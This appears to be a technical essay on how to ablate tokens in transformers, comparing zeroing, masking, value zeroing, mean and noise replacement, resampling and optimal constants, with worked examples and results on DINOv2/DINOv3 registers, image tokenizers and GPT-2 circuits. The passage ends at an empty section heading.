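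Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, masked sinks in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. In layer 12, the most attended token received 9.5% of the attention on average, and subtracting 10,000 from its attention score reduced this to below 0.001%. Over 553 prompts, the score for how well the picture matched the prompt changed by −0.0005 with masking in that layer and by +0.0009 with masking in layers 6, 12 and 18, neither distinguishable from zero. But the pictures changed about six times as much as when Wu and Summa masked the same number of random tokens. The sinks therefore influence the picture without measurably affecting how well it matches the prompt.

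Masking completely removes a token from one layer's sum, but the rest of the network may change in response. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) describes vision transformers in which masking the sink tokens causes other tokens to grow very large in their place.

Deleting tokens from the list isn't neutral either. In *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients*, Xu and Grefenstette (2026) deleted half of the 256 patch tokens in models that predict how a scene will look after an action. They kept the tokens to which the planning objective was most sensitive, and used KL divergence to measure how far the deletion shifted the predicted effects of an action among the remaining positions. In one design the shift was 0.077, compared with 0.265 for random deletion. In a second design, which differed only in how it received the action, the shift was 0.380, compared with 0.287 for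 random deletion, so the low-sensitivity tokens were evidently not safe to delete. Deletion can also renumber the tokens that follow, which masking avoids.

### Zeroing only the value

Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) had already introduced value zeroing for language models in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, to measure how much one word contributes to the representation of another. They set a word's value to zero in all heads of a layer, keep its query and key, and measure the cosine distance between the layer's new and original outputs for every other word.

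They argue against altering the token itself because its query, key and value all come from the same vector. Changing that vector therefore changes the attention pattern, so the experimenter is comparing two different patterns of information flow. In the worked example, zeroing the vector moved the other two weights from 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.58 and 0.21. Under value zeroing, the weights stay fixed and the output falls by exactly the token's weight times its value, 0.67 × 1.

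Mohebbi and colleagues tested value zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the grammatical form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". They hid the verb and had the language model BERT fill it in, which it did correctly in 96% of cases across several such tasks. A good measure should then assign a large contribution to "pictures". Value zeroing gave such words more weight than the other measures did in every layer, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores.

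That is good evidence that value zeroing identifies the words a layer relies on. But the altered network may not behave normally afterwards. In the example, the attention output shrinks to a third of its usual size, and later layers may rarely have received outputs that small in training. Mohebbi and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing outputs at the end of the same layer. Experiments that zero values in every layer and measure the final answer don't avoid it.

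### How a zeroed position fills up again

A zeroed token also attends to others. In a layer without biases, its query is zero, so its score with every token is zero and, as Gong notes, it receives the unweighted average of their values. If three visible tokens have values of 6, 3 and 0, the zeroed token receives 3. With biases, its query is a constant and the average is weighted, but the position still receives values from other tokens.

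The new content also affects the token's direction unusually strongly, and direction is all that normalisation preserves. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles to one of length 10 turns it by only about 6 degrees, whereas adding it to a zero vector determines the direction completely.

Jiang and colleagues add an extra token, initialized to zeros, to the input of a DINOv2 model trained without registers. They then redirect the few neurons that normally create high-norm outliers among the patches so that they act on this token instead. By the last layer, a linear probe on the token predicts the ImageNet class with 84.5% accuracy, slightly better than a probe on a trained register. Other starting vectors work about equally well. The redirected neurons make this a special case, but it shows that setting a token to zero at the input does not limit what its position later contains.

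Networks can also compensate for the loss of a token by using another in its place. Llama language models put a special marker at the start of every text, and most attention heads use this first position as a sink. Peng and colleagues removed the marker, so that an ordinary word came first. In Llama-3.2-1B, the share of heads giving the first position more than 30% of their attention fell from 90.3% to 79.5%. Almost all of the drop was in the first two layers. From the third layer onwards, the share fell only from 91.5% to 90.9%, so the network had rebuilt the sink on the ordinary word by then.

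Mistral-7B had no such fallback, and its share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which each word could attend only to a limited window of preceding text, so the first position was often out of range. Whether a network can compensate for an ablation may therefore depend on details of its training that have little to do with the token's contents.

### Which site tests which claim

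Many transformers add a position vector to each token before the first layer, to mark its place in the sequence. If the experimenter writes the zeros before this addition, the token enters the network as only its position vector. Suppose the token's content is (6, 8), with length 10, and its position vector is (0.6, −0.8), with length 1. The position vector is normally a small part of the sum, but when the content is zeroed it is all that remains, and normalisation scales it up to the length of any other token's vector.

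Zeroing a latent token before adding its position embedding removes the content but keeps the position, so it tests whether the output depends on the content. Zeroing the token after the addition removes both, so a drop in performance could come from losing either. The order doesn't matter in networks with rotary position encoding, which mark position by rotating queries and keys, because a rotated zero vector is still zero.

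FlatDINO's latent tokens have 64 or 128 numbers each, but its decoder works with vectors of 1,024, so the decoder has to widen each token before the first layer. If this step adds a bias, zeroing the latent token does not give the first layer a vector of zeros. Anyone reporting such an experiment should therefore say which vector they set to zero.

For an image tokenizer, the natural place to write the zero is the decoder's input. A single write there removes everything the encoder stored in the token, so anything that later fills the position must come from the other latent tokens or the decoder's own weights. This tests whether the reconstruction depends on the removed content. FlatDINO's decoder has 24 layers, so its heatmaps show the damage that remains after any compensation by those layers.

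Writing the zero only once is less conclusive for a register token, because the network processes the patch tokens alongside it at every layer. If the experimenter zeroes a register after layer 6, useful information from it may already have reached the patches, and new information from the patches can enter the register from layer 7 onwards. A small effect then shows only that the output depends little on what the register contained after layer 6.

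Writing zeros after every layer prevents the refilling. Parodi and colleagues do this in DINO models to test reliance on a register's whole trajectory through the network, and they caution that zeroing single layers or only late ones might reveal other dependencies. Zeroing after every layer tests whether the network needs something usable in this position at some depth. It also feeds the strange input to every layer, so a large drop in performance is harder to attribute to lost information.

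Masking or value zeroing in one layer at a time is a better way to find out which layer reads a token than zeroing the token's vector. Masking the token in layer 7 hides it from that layer only, and layer 8 can read it as usual. Zeroing its vector before layer 7 erases the running total from all earlier layers, which affects layer 7 and every layer after it. A sweep of single-layer masks can still miss a token that matters. If the patches can pick up the same information from a register in layer 4 or in layer 9, masking the register in just one of those layers may change almost nothing, even though masking it in both does serious damage.

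A vector can also be zeroed at successive depths. If zeroing after layer 3 harms the output and zeroing after layer 9 doesn't, the vector's information has probably passed to the other tokens between those layers. Zeroing a register after the last layer is a useful check on the code. The output should be exactly the same, because no attention layers remain to pass the register's information to other tokens. Any difference means the experimenter has overwritten the wrong vector or the final readout includes the register.

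### Making a zero token inert

Gong proposes to change the network so that a zero vector really does count as absent. The modified attention, called OAttention, gives every token a presence between 0 and 1, computed from its vector $h_i$ before normalisation discards the length:

$$p_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^2}{\tau + \|h_i\|^2}$$

The constant $\tau$ is small. With $\tau = 10^{-6}$, a token of length 1 has a presence of 0.999999, while a zero vector has a presence of exactly 0. Apart from a tiny constant that handles the case of no tokens at all, the output for token $i$ is

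$$p_i\,\frac{\sum_j p_j\,e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$. The factor $p_j$ removes a zero token from both sums, so zeroing the first token in the worked example now gives 3.718/3.718 = 1, the same as masking. The factor $p_i$ in front stops a zero token from collecting the average of the others.

To test this, Gong trained small transformers on five standard datasets, including Iris flowers and handwritten digits, and then added all-zero tokens to the trained models' inputs. These tokens replaced nothing, so the models lost no information and any change in their predictions was a side effect of the zeros. Under standard attention, one zero token shifted the predictions by 0.074 (the root mean square over test cases) and four shifted them by 0.218. Under OAttention, the shifts were 0.00004 and 0.00016. The added tokens stayed at exactly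 zero under OAttention, but under standard attention their largest values reached 1.8 to 7.4 by the final layer.

Parts of a network other than attention can also make a zeroed token nonzero. In a second experiment, Gong inserted the zeros before adding the position vectors and used LayerNorm and feed-forward networks with their usual biases. The largest number in an added token then reached 7.98 with either kind of attention. This number stayed at zero only when Gong also multiplied the position vectors and the outputs of those other components by the token's presence.

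The contrast is clear, but the test used small models, with two layers and vectors of 32 numbers, and small datasets of 150 to 1,797 rows. Iris has only four measurements per flower, so a single zero token is a large addition. By the $Z/(Z+1)$ rule, dilution should be much weaker among hundreds of image patches. The shifts measure how far predictions moved, not whether they got worse.

Gong also added the modification to TabPFN v3, a pretrained model for tables, without retraining it. With $\tau = 10^{-8}$, prediction error rose by an average of 0.09% with OAttention alone and 0.18% with most of the other components modified too. With $\tau = 1$, the version with more components modified raised error by 47%, because the presence factors then weakened ordinary tokens as well. An experimenter who only wants to hide a latent token from the others can get the same effect by masking it in every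 layer, which doesn't require changing the model or choosing $\tau$.

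## What to put in the token's place

Masking avoids a vector of zeros by removing the token from attention. Another way is to leave the position visible and fill it with something closer to what the network received in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, makes the basic objection that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network. The alternatives also have problems, and they don't all test the same thing.

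### The replacements

Let $z_i^{(n)}$ be latent token $i$ for input $n$. Each test below overwrites this vector, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the original. The tests differ only in the replacement vector.

| Replacement | New vector | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Content and presence | Only the position itself |
| Mean | $\mu_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n z_i^{(n)}$ | Whatever differs between inputs | Whatever all inputs share |
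| Matched noise | $\mu_i + \sigma_i \odot \varepsilon$ | Content, and relations between the token's numbers | The mean and variance of each number |
| Resampling | $z_i^{(m)}$ | The link to this input | A real token, with another input's content |
| Matched counterfactual | $z_i^{(\pi(n))}$ | One chosen property of the input | Everything the two inputs share |
| Repeated token | $z_1^{(n)}$ in every position | Differences between the tokens | The first token's content and the number of tokens |
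| Best constant | $a_i^*$ | Whatever differs between inputs | The fixed value that does least damage |
| Oracle injection | $g(y^{(n)})$ | The model's own version of the content | The correct intermediate answer |

Here $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviation of each number in the token, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $m$ is another input picked at random. The input $\pi(n)$ matches $n$ in all but one respect, and $g$ turns the correct intermediate answer $y^{(n)}$ into a vector.

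An experimenter who replaces latent tokens with their mean should average each position separately, because each token has its own role. Averaging can also produce a vector unlike any of the originals. If a token is (3, 4) for half the inputs and (3, −4) for the rest, its mean is (3, 0), which has length 3 instead of 5. Normalisation corrects the length, but the token never points in that direction. Sample size seems to matter less. When Parodi and colleagues computed register means from 100 images instead of 5,000, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

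Matched noise reproduces each number's mean and variance but not how the numbers vary together. Two numbers that are always equal in real tokens will almost never match in the noise, because each is drawn separately. Resampling avoids this because the new vector is a real token, but it may not fit with the rest of the computation. Parodi and colleagues shuffle registers between images separately at each layer, so one position can hold values from different images at successive layers.

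A matched counterfactual reduces such conflicts. In a well-known test of GPT-2, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and the right answer is "John". The counterfactual has the same sentence structure but different names, so swapping in its internal values changes who is involved and little else. However, someone has to design a suitable counterfactual for every input. The replacement also depends on the original input, so it may contain information that helps the model answer.

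The repeated token and oracle injection come from the test suite that Zhang and colleagues built for thought tokens. If accuracy doesn't drop when every thought token is a copy of the first, the model may benefit from having several positions, but it doesn't need their contents to differ. Oracle injection tests whether the model would use good content if the thought tokens contained it. Zhang and colleagues compare it with injecting random vectors from a matching distribution, because a gain might come from the injected vectors' distribution rather than their content.

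### Lost information and misleading information

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson propose using the best constant and distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. One is deletion, in which later layers lose information about the input that they would have used. The other is spoofing, in which the replacement supplies false information. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or that information may conflict with the remaining tokens and produce a state that never occurred in training.

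They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original answer is $\ln 2 = 0.69$. If the component instead holds its value for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. The true information is absent in both cases, so the gap between the two divergences comes entirely from spoofing.

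Spoofing overlaps with distribution shift but isn't the same thing. A resampled token can carry misleading information even when it is ordinary, while a vector unlike anything in training can be harmless if later layers process it the same way as the original.

### Three small cases

Different replacements can give different results even for a simple unit that reads a single number. Suppose a token is 4 for half the inputs and 6 for the rest, and a later unit outputs 1 if it receives anything from 3 to 7 and 0 otherwise. The intact output is always 1. Replacing the token with zero changes the output to 0 on every input, while replacing it with its mean, 5, leaves the output at 1. The network depends on the token's presence but not its content, and a researcher who tried only zero would probably conclude that the content matters.

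In the second case, the token is +1 or −1, equally often, and the unit squares it. The output is again always 1, so the token's content is again irrelevant. But the token's mean is 0, a value it never takes, and replacing the token with that mean drops the output to 0. Mean-substitution is the same operation as zeroing here, so it is misleading in the same way.

For comparison, let a third unit simply copy a token that is +1 or −1, so that the content does matter. The average squared change in the output is:

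| Replacement | Works only from 3 to 7 | Squares the token | Copies the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched noise | 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| Resampling | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Best constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, matched noise fails only when it is more than two standard deviations from 5, which happens about 5% of the time. In the second, it does more damage than zero-ablation because its squares average 1 but vary widely. Only resampling and the best constant show zero damage wherever the content is irrelevant. For the copying unit, resampling shows twice as much damage as the best constant, because half the time it inserts the opposite sign, which gives an error of 2, or 4 when squared.

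In the copying case, the mean is the best constant to put in the token's place. Li and Janson point out that this holds whenever the output depends linearly on the token and damage is measured by squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, so the mean is not guaranteed to be the best constant for them.

### Why the best constant can't do worse

Let $g(a)$ be the average loss, over all inputs, when the position holds the fixed vector $a$:

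$$g(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(\dots, a, \dots;\, r^{(n)}),\; f(\dots, z_i^{(n)}, \dots;\, r^{(n)})\big), \qquad a_i^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a)$$

The loss $L$ compares the altered output with the intact one. Zeroing scores $g(0)$ and mean-substitution scores $g(\mu_i)$, so neither can score below $g(a_i^*)$, the minimum of $g$. Matched noise and resampling use random replacements that are independent of the input, so their expected scores are averages of values of $g$ and can't be below the minimum either. All of these methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond $g(a_i^*)$ to spoofing.

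They tested this on the sentences about Mary and John, replacing the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. Damage is the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction:

| Replacement | Average damage | Best constant's damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
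| Resampling | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

About 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component was therefore avoidable without giving the model any more information about the input. Zeroing also produces the importance ranking least similar to the counterfactual's, so its scores aren't simply too high by a constant factor. The best constant and the counterfactual cause similar damage for the median component, but their average damage differs more than eightfold, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

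The guarantee covers only the loss that the constant minimises, on the inputs used to choose it. A constant chosen for KL divergence could still lower accuracy more than the mean does. The experimenter also has to find the constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the vector in the direction that reduces the loss. In the squaring case, the loss is $(a^2-1)^2$, whose slope is zero at the mean of 0, so the search would never leave the mean. Starting from 0.1 would lead to the right answer. A real network is unlikely to have a slope of exactly zero at the mean, but trying several starting points is an easy precaution.

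Even the true minimum can include some spoofing. Suppose two tokens always hold the same sign, both +1 or both −1, and a unit multiplies them, so the output is always 1. Replacing one token with a constant $a$ turns the output into $a$ or $-a$, and the average squared change is $1 + a^2$, which is at least 1 for any $a$. The damage comes entirely from the mismatch between the tokens. Replacing both with their values from another input would keep them consistent and leave the output unchanged.

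A constant optimised to preserve the output may cause the opposite error by activating a route through the network that the intact model never used for this task. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant routes. The optimised constant is therefore most useful as a check on large effects. If zeroing a token does great damage but replacing it with some fixed vector does almost none, the network doesn't need that token's content for the outputs being measured.

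### When zeros exaggerate and when they flatter

Most comparisons of replacements come from research on circuits, the small sets of components that perform a particular task in a language model. These experiments usually replace what one attention head or feed-forward unit adds to the residual stream and leave the rest of the stream intact. Zeroing a latent token's whole vector is more drastic, so the effect sizes found in circuit research may not apply to it.

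Zero-ablation often seems too harsh. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tried to shrink GPT-2 to the parts it needs for predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. When they removed components, which is equivalent to zeroing their outputs, accuracy collapsed once the size reduction passed about 20%. When they instead replaced each removed component with its average output, they could discard 142 of the 144 attention heads, reducing the model's size by 33%, and still get every answer right. They attribute the difference to later components having adapted to those average outputs and receiving unfamiliar input without them.

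Oskin (2026) found the opposite bias in *Through the Looking Glass*. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2's architecture and identified the components that contribute most to each prediction. Replacing those components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampling, so the choice of replacement made little difference. When Oskin instead kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of the predictions stayed the same with zeros, compared with 5% for means and 3% for resampling.

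Zeroing everything outside the circuit makes the circuit look better than it is here, because much of the network lowers the score of the word it finally predicts. In Oskin's model, these negative contributions were typically twenty times as large as the net contribution left after cancellation. Suppose the circuit gives the predicted word a lead of 6 over its closest rival and everything else reduces that lead by 4, leaving 2. Zeroing everything else raises the lead to 6. If the other components reduce the lead by 7 on an average input, replacing them with their means changes the lead to −1, and the model predicts the rival instead.

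In a related test, Oskin found that the model still produced the same word in 12% of cases with every component at the position zeroed, so part of a survival rate can be unrelated to any circuit. But the 3% isn't a cleaner estimate than the 33%, because resampled components add evidence for other words that the circuit wouldn't normally have to outweigh. The choice of replacement matters more in the second experiment because that experiment replaces nearly the whole network. The same concern would apply to an image tokenizer if someone kept one latent token and replaced the other 31.

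*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar case. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison group of heads with scores near zero preserved 69.9% of the accuracy when the experimenters zeroed all the other heads. Zeroing the comparison group reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper's explanation is that zeroing the other heads can remove interference, or that the heads duplicate one another's work.

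But even in experiments of this kind, zeros don't reliably make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that isolated circuits kept 14% to 68% accuracy under mean-ablation, whereas zero-ablation caused an almost total collapse in models with 410 million parameters or more. The collapse in these larger models depended on what the zeros replaced. They kept 35% to 90% accuracy when zeros replaced whole components, but at most 0.5% when zeros replaced individual connections.

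Means are also open to objections, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three. A mean can itself be unlike the values the network normally produces, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may rely on. The paper uses means anyway, partly because getting its circuits to pass a test was much harder with values drawn from the full range of training text.

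Sometimes the choice of replacement does not change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models that learn from examples to add two numbers and then add 1 to the sum. Ablating a group of attention heads reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value from a matched prompt. General damage to the network would be unlikely to make it switch to correct ordinary addition, so the result is convincing even with zeros.

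Agreement between replacements is weaker evidence when the replacements are nearly identical. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged language models by zeroing their weights, the trained numbers that the network multiplies its vectors by. As a check on one model, they repeated part of the experiment, replacing weights with the overall mean of their matrix instead of zero. The shift in next-word probabilities typically differed by only about 2% between the two methods. Weights average close to zero, and the replacement values were only 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. Column means were larger, at 4.9% of the weights' size, and with them the typical difference rose to about 55%.

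The generated text was less stable than the probabilities. On a standardised scale, texts produced with zeros and with the overall mean were 1.37 apart on average, further than the 1.16 between the two kinds of damage that the check compared, although the general direction of the contrast stayed the same. The same caution applies to latent tokens that average close to zero, as FlatDINO's might, because replacing them with the mean is almost the same as zeroing them. Agreement between the two methods then doesn't show that either provides an ordinary input. Comparing the length of the mean vector with that of a typical token before the experiment would show whether the mean is too close to zero.

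### Training a network to expect missing tokens

If a network regularly meets missing tokens in training, their absence is no longer strange. One-D-Piece and the two tokenizers from Schenkel and colleagues learned from lists cut short at random, a technique known as nested dropout. If every length $r$ from 1 to $n$ is equally likely, as in the work of Schenkel and colleagues, token $i$ reaches the decoder with probability

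$$P(r \ge i) = \frac{n - i + 1}{n}$$

With 256 tokens, the first is always there, the 129th is there half the time, and the last appears for one picture in 256.

This trains the decoder on lists that stop early, but never on a list with token 3 missing and tokens 4 to 256 in place. Zeroing a token in the middle therefore still gives it an input unlike those it was trained on. A fairer test compares the reconstruction from the first $i-1$ tokens with the one from the first $i$. Both are lists of the kind used in training, and the difference shows what token $i$ adds to the tokens before it.

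That comparison works only if training included both lengths. *FlexTok* (2025) compares schedules for an image tokenizer and notes that drawing from all 256 lengths leaves each with roughly 1/256 of the training samples. Restricting training to powers of two reduces the number of lengths to nine, so each gets far more samples. But training then always includes or drops tokens 129 to 256 together, so the experimenter can't isolate any one token's contribution.

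A model will be used to zeros at any position only if training puts them there. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) describes a way to do this for text. For each text, the trainer draws a dropout rate $\rho$ between 0 and 1, then sets the vector at each position to zero with probability $\rho$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so any number of zeros can appear anywhere in the sequence. However, the zeros enter only at the decoder's input, so zeroing vectors after layer 6 would still give the later layers a kind of input they didn't receive in training.

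The drawback is that the training changes what the tokens hold. If each token is missing half the time, a fact stored in one token is lost half the time, but a fact copied into two is lost only a quarter of the time. Training therefore favors copies. Li and Janson make this objection to dropout as a remedy for spoofing. Zeroing would measure deletion accurately in such a network, but the network would spread its computation over more components and be harder to analyze. Zeroing one token might change little simply because the training had led another token to store the same thing.

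Nested dropout instead encourages a tokenizer to put important information in the early tokens, since they are the least likely to be dropped. According to *Variable-Length Tokenization via Learnable Global Merging for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the broad meaning of a picture moves to the front of the list and fine detail to the back. In *ChannelTok* (2026), the first tokens carried the important information and later ones refined it, whereas the same tokenizer trained without nested dropout conveyed little of the picture's meaning until the last few tokens were added. Late tokens may end up underused, and *ZipTok3D* (2026) mentions ReTok, a method designed to correct this.

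Training can move information out of the latent tokens and into another input to the decoder. The tokenizer in *Semantic-Aware Prefix Learning for Token-Efficient Image Generation* (2026) gives its decoder a second set of vectors that describe the image's meaning. Training sometimes drops every latent token, so the decoder must reconstruct what it can from the second set. This deliberately makes those vectors carry more information.

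The number of tokens can itself carry information. *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization* (2026) trains a tokenizer to keep more tokens for complex pictures and fewer for simple ones. Its decoder could learn that a short list of tokens means a simple picture. Cutting the list for a crowded street scene would then remove details of the scene and also wrongly indicate that the scene is simple.

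Retraining also replaces the network under study. A version of FlatDINO trained with missing tokens might work well with a zero in position 26, but its token 26 might have nothing to do with the background.

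## Telling lost information from an unfamiliar input in register tokens

Zeroing the four registers of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, cuts its classification accuracy by more than half. Nearly all of this loss disappeared when Parodi and colleagues instead filled the same positions with averages, noise or values from other images. The large drop must therefore come mainly from the zeros themselves rather than from the loss of what the registers contained. How far this conclusion extends depends on the size of the model and on what its features are used for.

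### Why vision models have registers

Darcet and colleagues added registers because DINOv2 was overwriting some of its patch tokens, the high-norm outliers, with information about the whole picture. A linear probe recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. A linear probe for aircraft type was right 17.1% of the time with an ordinary patch token, 79.1% with an outlier and 87.3% with the [CLS] token.

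The outliers made DINOv2's features less useful for locating objects. LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches, correctly located an object in 35.3% of the pictures in one collection using features from DINOv2 without registers, and in 55.4% using features from DINOv2 with registers. The large norms and much of the information about the whole picture also moved from the outliers to the registers.

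In DINOv2, only the three largest of six model sizes produced outliers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports outliers in some small models from other families, but not in the base size of DINOv2. Parodi and colleagues tested the small and base sizes, where DINOv2 had no outliers for the registers to replace.

### Zeros and three other replacements

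Parodi and colleagues compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 trained with four registers, and DINOv3, which also has four. DINOv3's training differs in several ways, including a loss term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. All the models have 12 layers. The small models have about 21 million parameters and use vectors of 384 numbers, and the base models have 86 million parameters and use vectors of 768.

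The experimenters overwrote all four registers after every layer, then used the features from the last layer for four tasks:

- Classification: a linear classifier reads the [CLS] token and chooses among 1,000 ImageNet classes. It trains on 40,000 pictures and is tested on 10,000.
- Retrieval: given one altered copy of a photograph, the program looks for the other copy of it among 2,000 photographs.
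- Correspondence: the program matches patches between two altered copies of a photograph. A match counts as correct if it is within one patch of the true position.
- Segmentation: a linear classifier labels each patch as background or one of 20 kinds of object. The score measures the overlap between the predicted and true areas.

An earlier post by Parodi, *How Register Tokens Reshape Information Flow in Vision Transformers*, reports the same losses but describes zeroing the registers only at the final layer. That description can't be right, because zeroing a register after the last layer leaves the other tokens unchanged.

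The small models gave these results, in per cent:

| Registers replaced with | Classification, DINOv2 | Classification, DINOv3 | Correspondence, DINOv2 | Correspondence, DINOv3 | Segmentation, DINOv2 | Segmentation, DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact) | 67.3 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 64.3 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 67.0 | 62.1 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 78.6 |
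| Matched noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Values from other pictures | 67.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 78.6 |

The base models behaved the same way. Zeroing lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy from 73.3% to 36.8% and its segmentation score from 83.4% to 59.6%. DINOv2 with registers lost 19.3 points in classification and 8.2 in segmentation. None of the other replacements lowered any score by more than 0.8 points.

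Accuracy measured on 10,000 pictures has a sampling error of about half a point, so the small changes in classification accuracy could be noise. But the correspondence score fell in all twelve comparisons (three replacements in each of four models), by an average of 0.5 points. The comparisons aren't independent, but the registers' content may well contribute slightly to this task, though it accounts for only a small part of the damage from zeroing.

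### What the controls rule out

To test whether any four zero vectors would do this much damage, Parodi and colleagues zeroed four random patches instead. Classification fell by 1.0 point in the small DINOv2 with registers, by 0.5 in the small DINOv3, and by at most 2.3 in any model. The damage therefore depends on where the zeros are.

However, registers get far more attention than patches. In the last layer of the small models, the [CLS] token gives 17.9% of its attention to the four registers in DINOv2 and 29.1% in DINOv3, or about 4.5% and 7.3% per register. Even if all the rest went to the patches, each patch would get only 0.3% to 0.4%. A random patch also holds little information that its neighbours lack. Zeroing it should therefore do little harm whether the damage from zeroing comes from lost information or from an unfamiliar input, so this control can't distinguish the two.

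Another control replaced the [CLS] token with its mean. Classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Parodi and colleagues conclude that the [CLS] token's content is specific to the picture, and that the insensitivity to replacement is specific to registers. The result does show that mean-substitution can expose a token whose content matters. But it was almost guaranteed, because they overwrote the token after every layer, including the last, so the classifier received the same vector for every picture.

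A register's content can reach the output only indirectly, through attention, and the [CLS] control doesn't show that mean-substitution would detect content that travels this way. The small DINOv2 without registers allows a harder test. Zeroing its [CLS] token lowers segmentation by 37.1 points, although the segmentation classifier reads only patches. Replacing the token with its mean instead would show whether the patches depend on its content or only on its presence.

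That test would also bear on another of the paper's conclusions. In the small models with registers, zeroing the [CLS] token lowers segmentation by less than a point, and Parodi and colleagues infer that registers protect the patches from dependence on [CLS]. But this comparison uses only zeros, so some of the 37.1-point loss may be an exaggeration like the one they found when zeroing registers.

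### Measuring the disturbance inside the network

A replacement might leave the score unchanged because it hardly changed anything in the network. To check this, Parodi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each patch's features before and after the replacement. In the small DINOv2, the similarity was 0.605 with zeros and 0.952 to 0.959 with the other replacements. In the small DINOv3, it was 0.584 with zeros and 0.998 to 0.999 with the others.

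They also compared attention patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of weights $p$ and $q$ are from their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

The divergence is zero if the two patterns are identical. In the three-token example from the section on where to write the zero, zeroing the first token changed the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, a divergence of 0.11 using natural logarithms.

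The divergence is zero in the first layer, because the experimenters haven't overwritten anything yet, and it grows with depth. Parodi and colleagues report in their supplement that by the last layer of the small models, zeroing registers produced a divergence of 0.144 in DINOv2 and 0.177 in DINOv3, while mean-substitution produced only 0.005 and 0.001.

Replacing the registers with their mean values removes everything in them that is specific to the picture, just as zeroing does, yet it barely changes the attention pattern. This is better evidence that the zeros were an unfamiliar input than the effect's growth with depth. That growth doesn't prove unfamiliarity, because lost information could also have effects that accumulate, and the experimenters write new zeros after every layer.

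Both diagnostics measure how much the network's internal values changed, but not whether the new values are unusual. An experimenter could test this directly by comparing the altered patch vectors with those of many intact pictures. If one number in these vectors averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a change from 5 to 6 is unremarkable, but a change to 0 is far outside the normal range. If the altered vectors resemble those of ordinary pictures, distribution shift is a less likely explanation for the damage.

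### Why classification and retrieval disagree

Zeroing the registers of the small DINOv2 lowered classification by 18.9 points but retrieval by only 0.6, perhaps partly because retrieval is easy. The intact model finds the other copy of a photograph almost every time, and may be able to do so from colours and textures without recognising the object.

Retrieval also compares altered features with other altered features, so a change that affects all pictures in the same way may not affect the results. Suppose cats have the features (1, 0) and dogs have (0, 1), and a classifier labels a picture "cat" if the first number is larger and "dog" if the second is. If an ablation rotates every vector by 90 degrees, cats become (0, 1) and dogs become (−1, 0), and the classifier labels them all as dogs. The cosine similarities between pictures don't change, so retrieval is unaffected. A classifier trained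 on the rotated vectors would also be right every time.

Parodi and colleagues don't specify whether they trained a new classifier for each replacement. If they reused one trained on intact features, some of the 18.9 points may reflect a change in how the features represent the class instead of a loss of information about it. If they trained a new one each time, zeroing did make the class harder for a linear classifier to read. An experimenter can separate these effects by reporting scores for both a classifier trained on intact features and one retrained for each replacement.

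### How demanding were the replacements?

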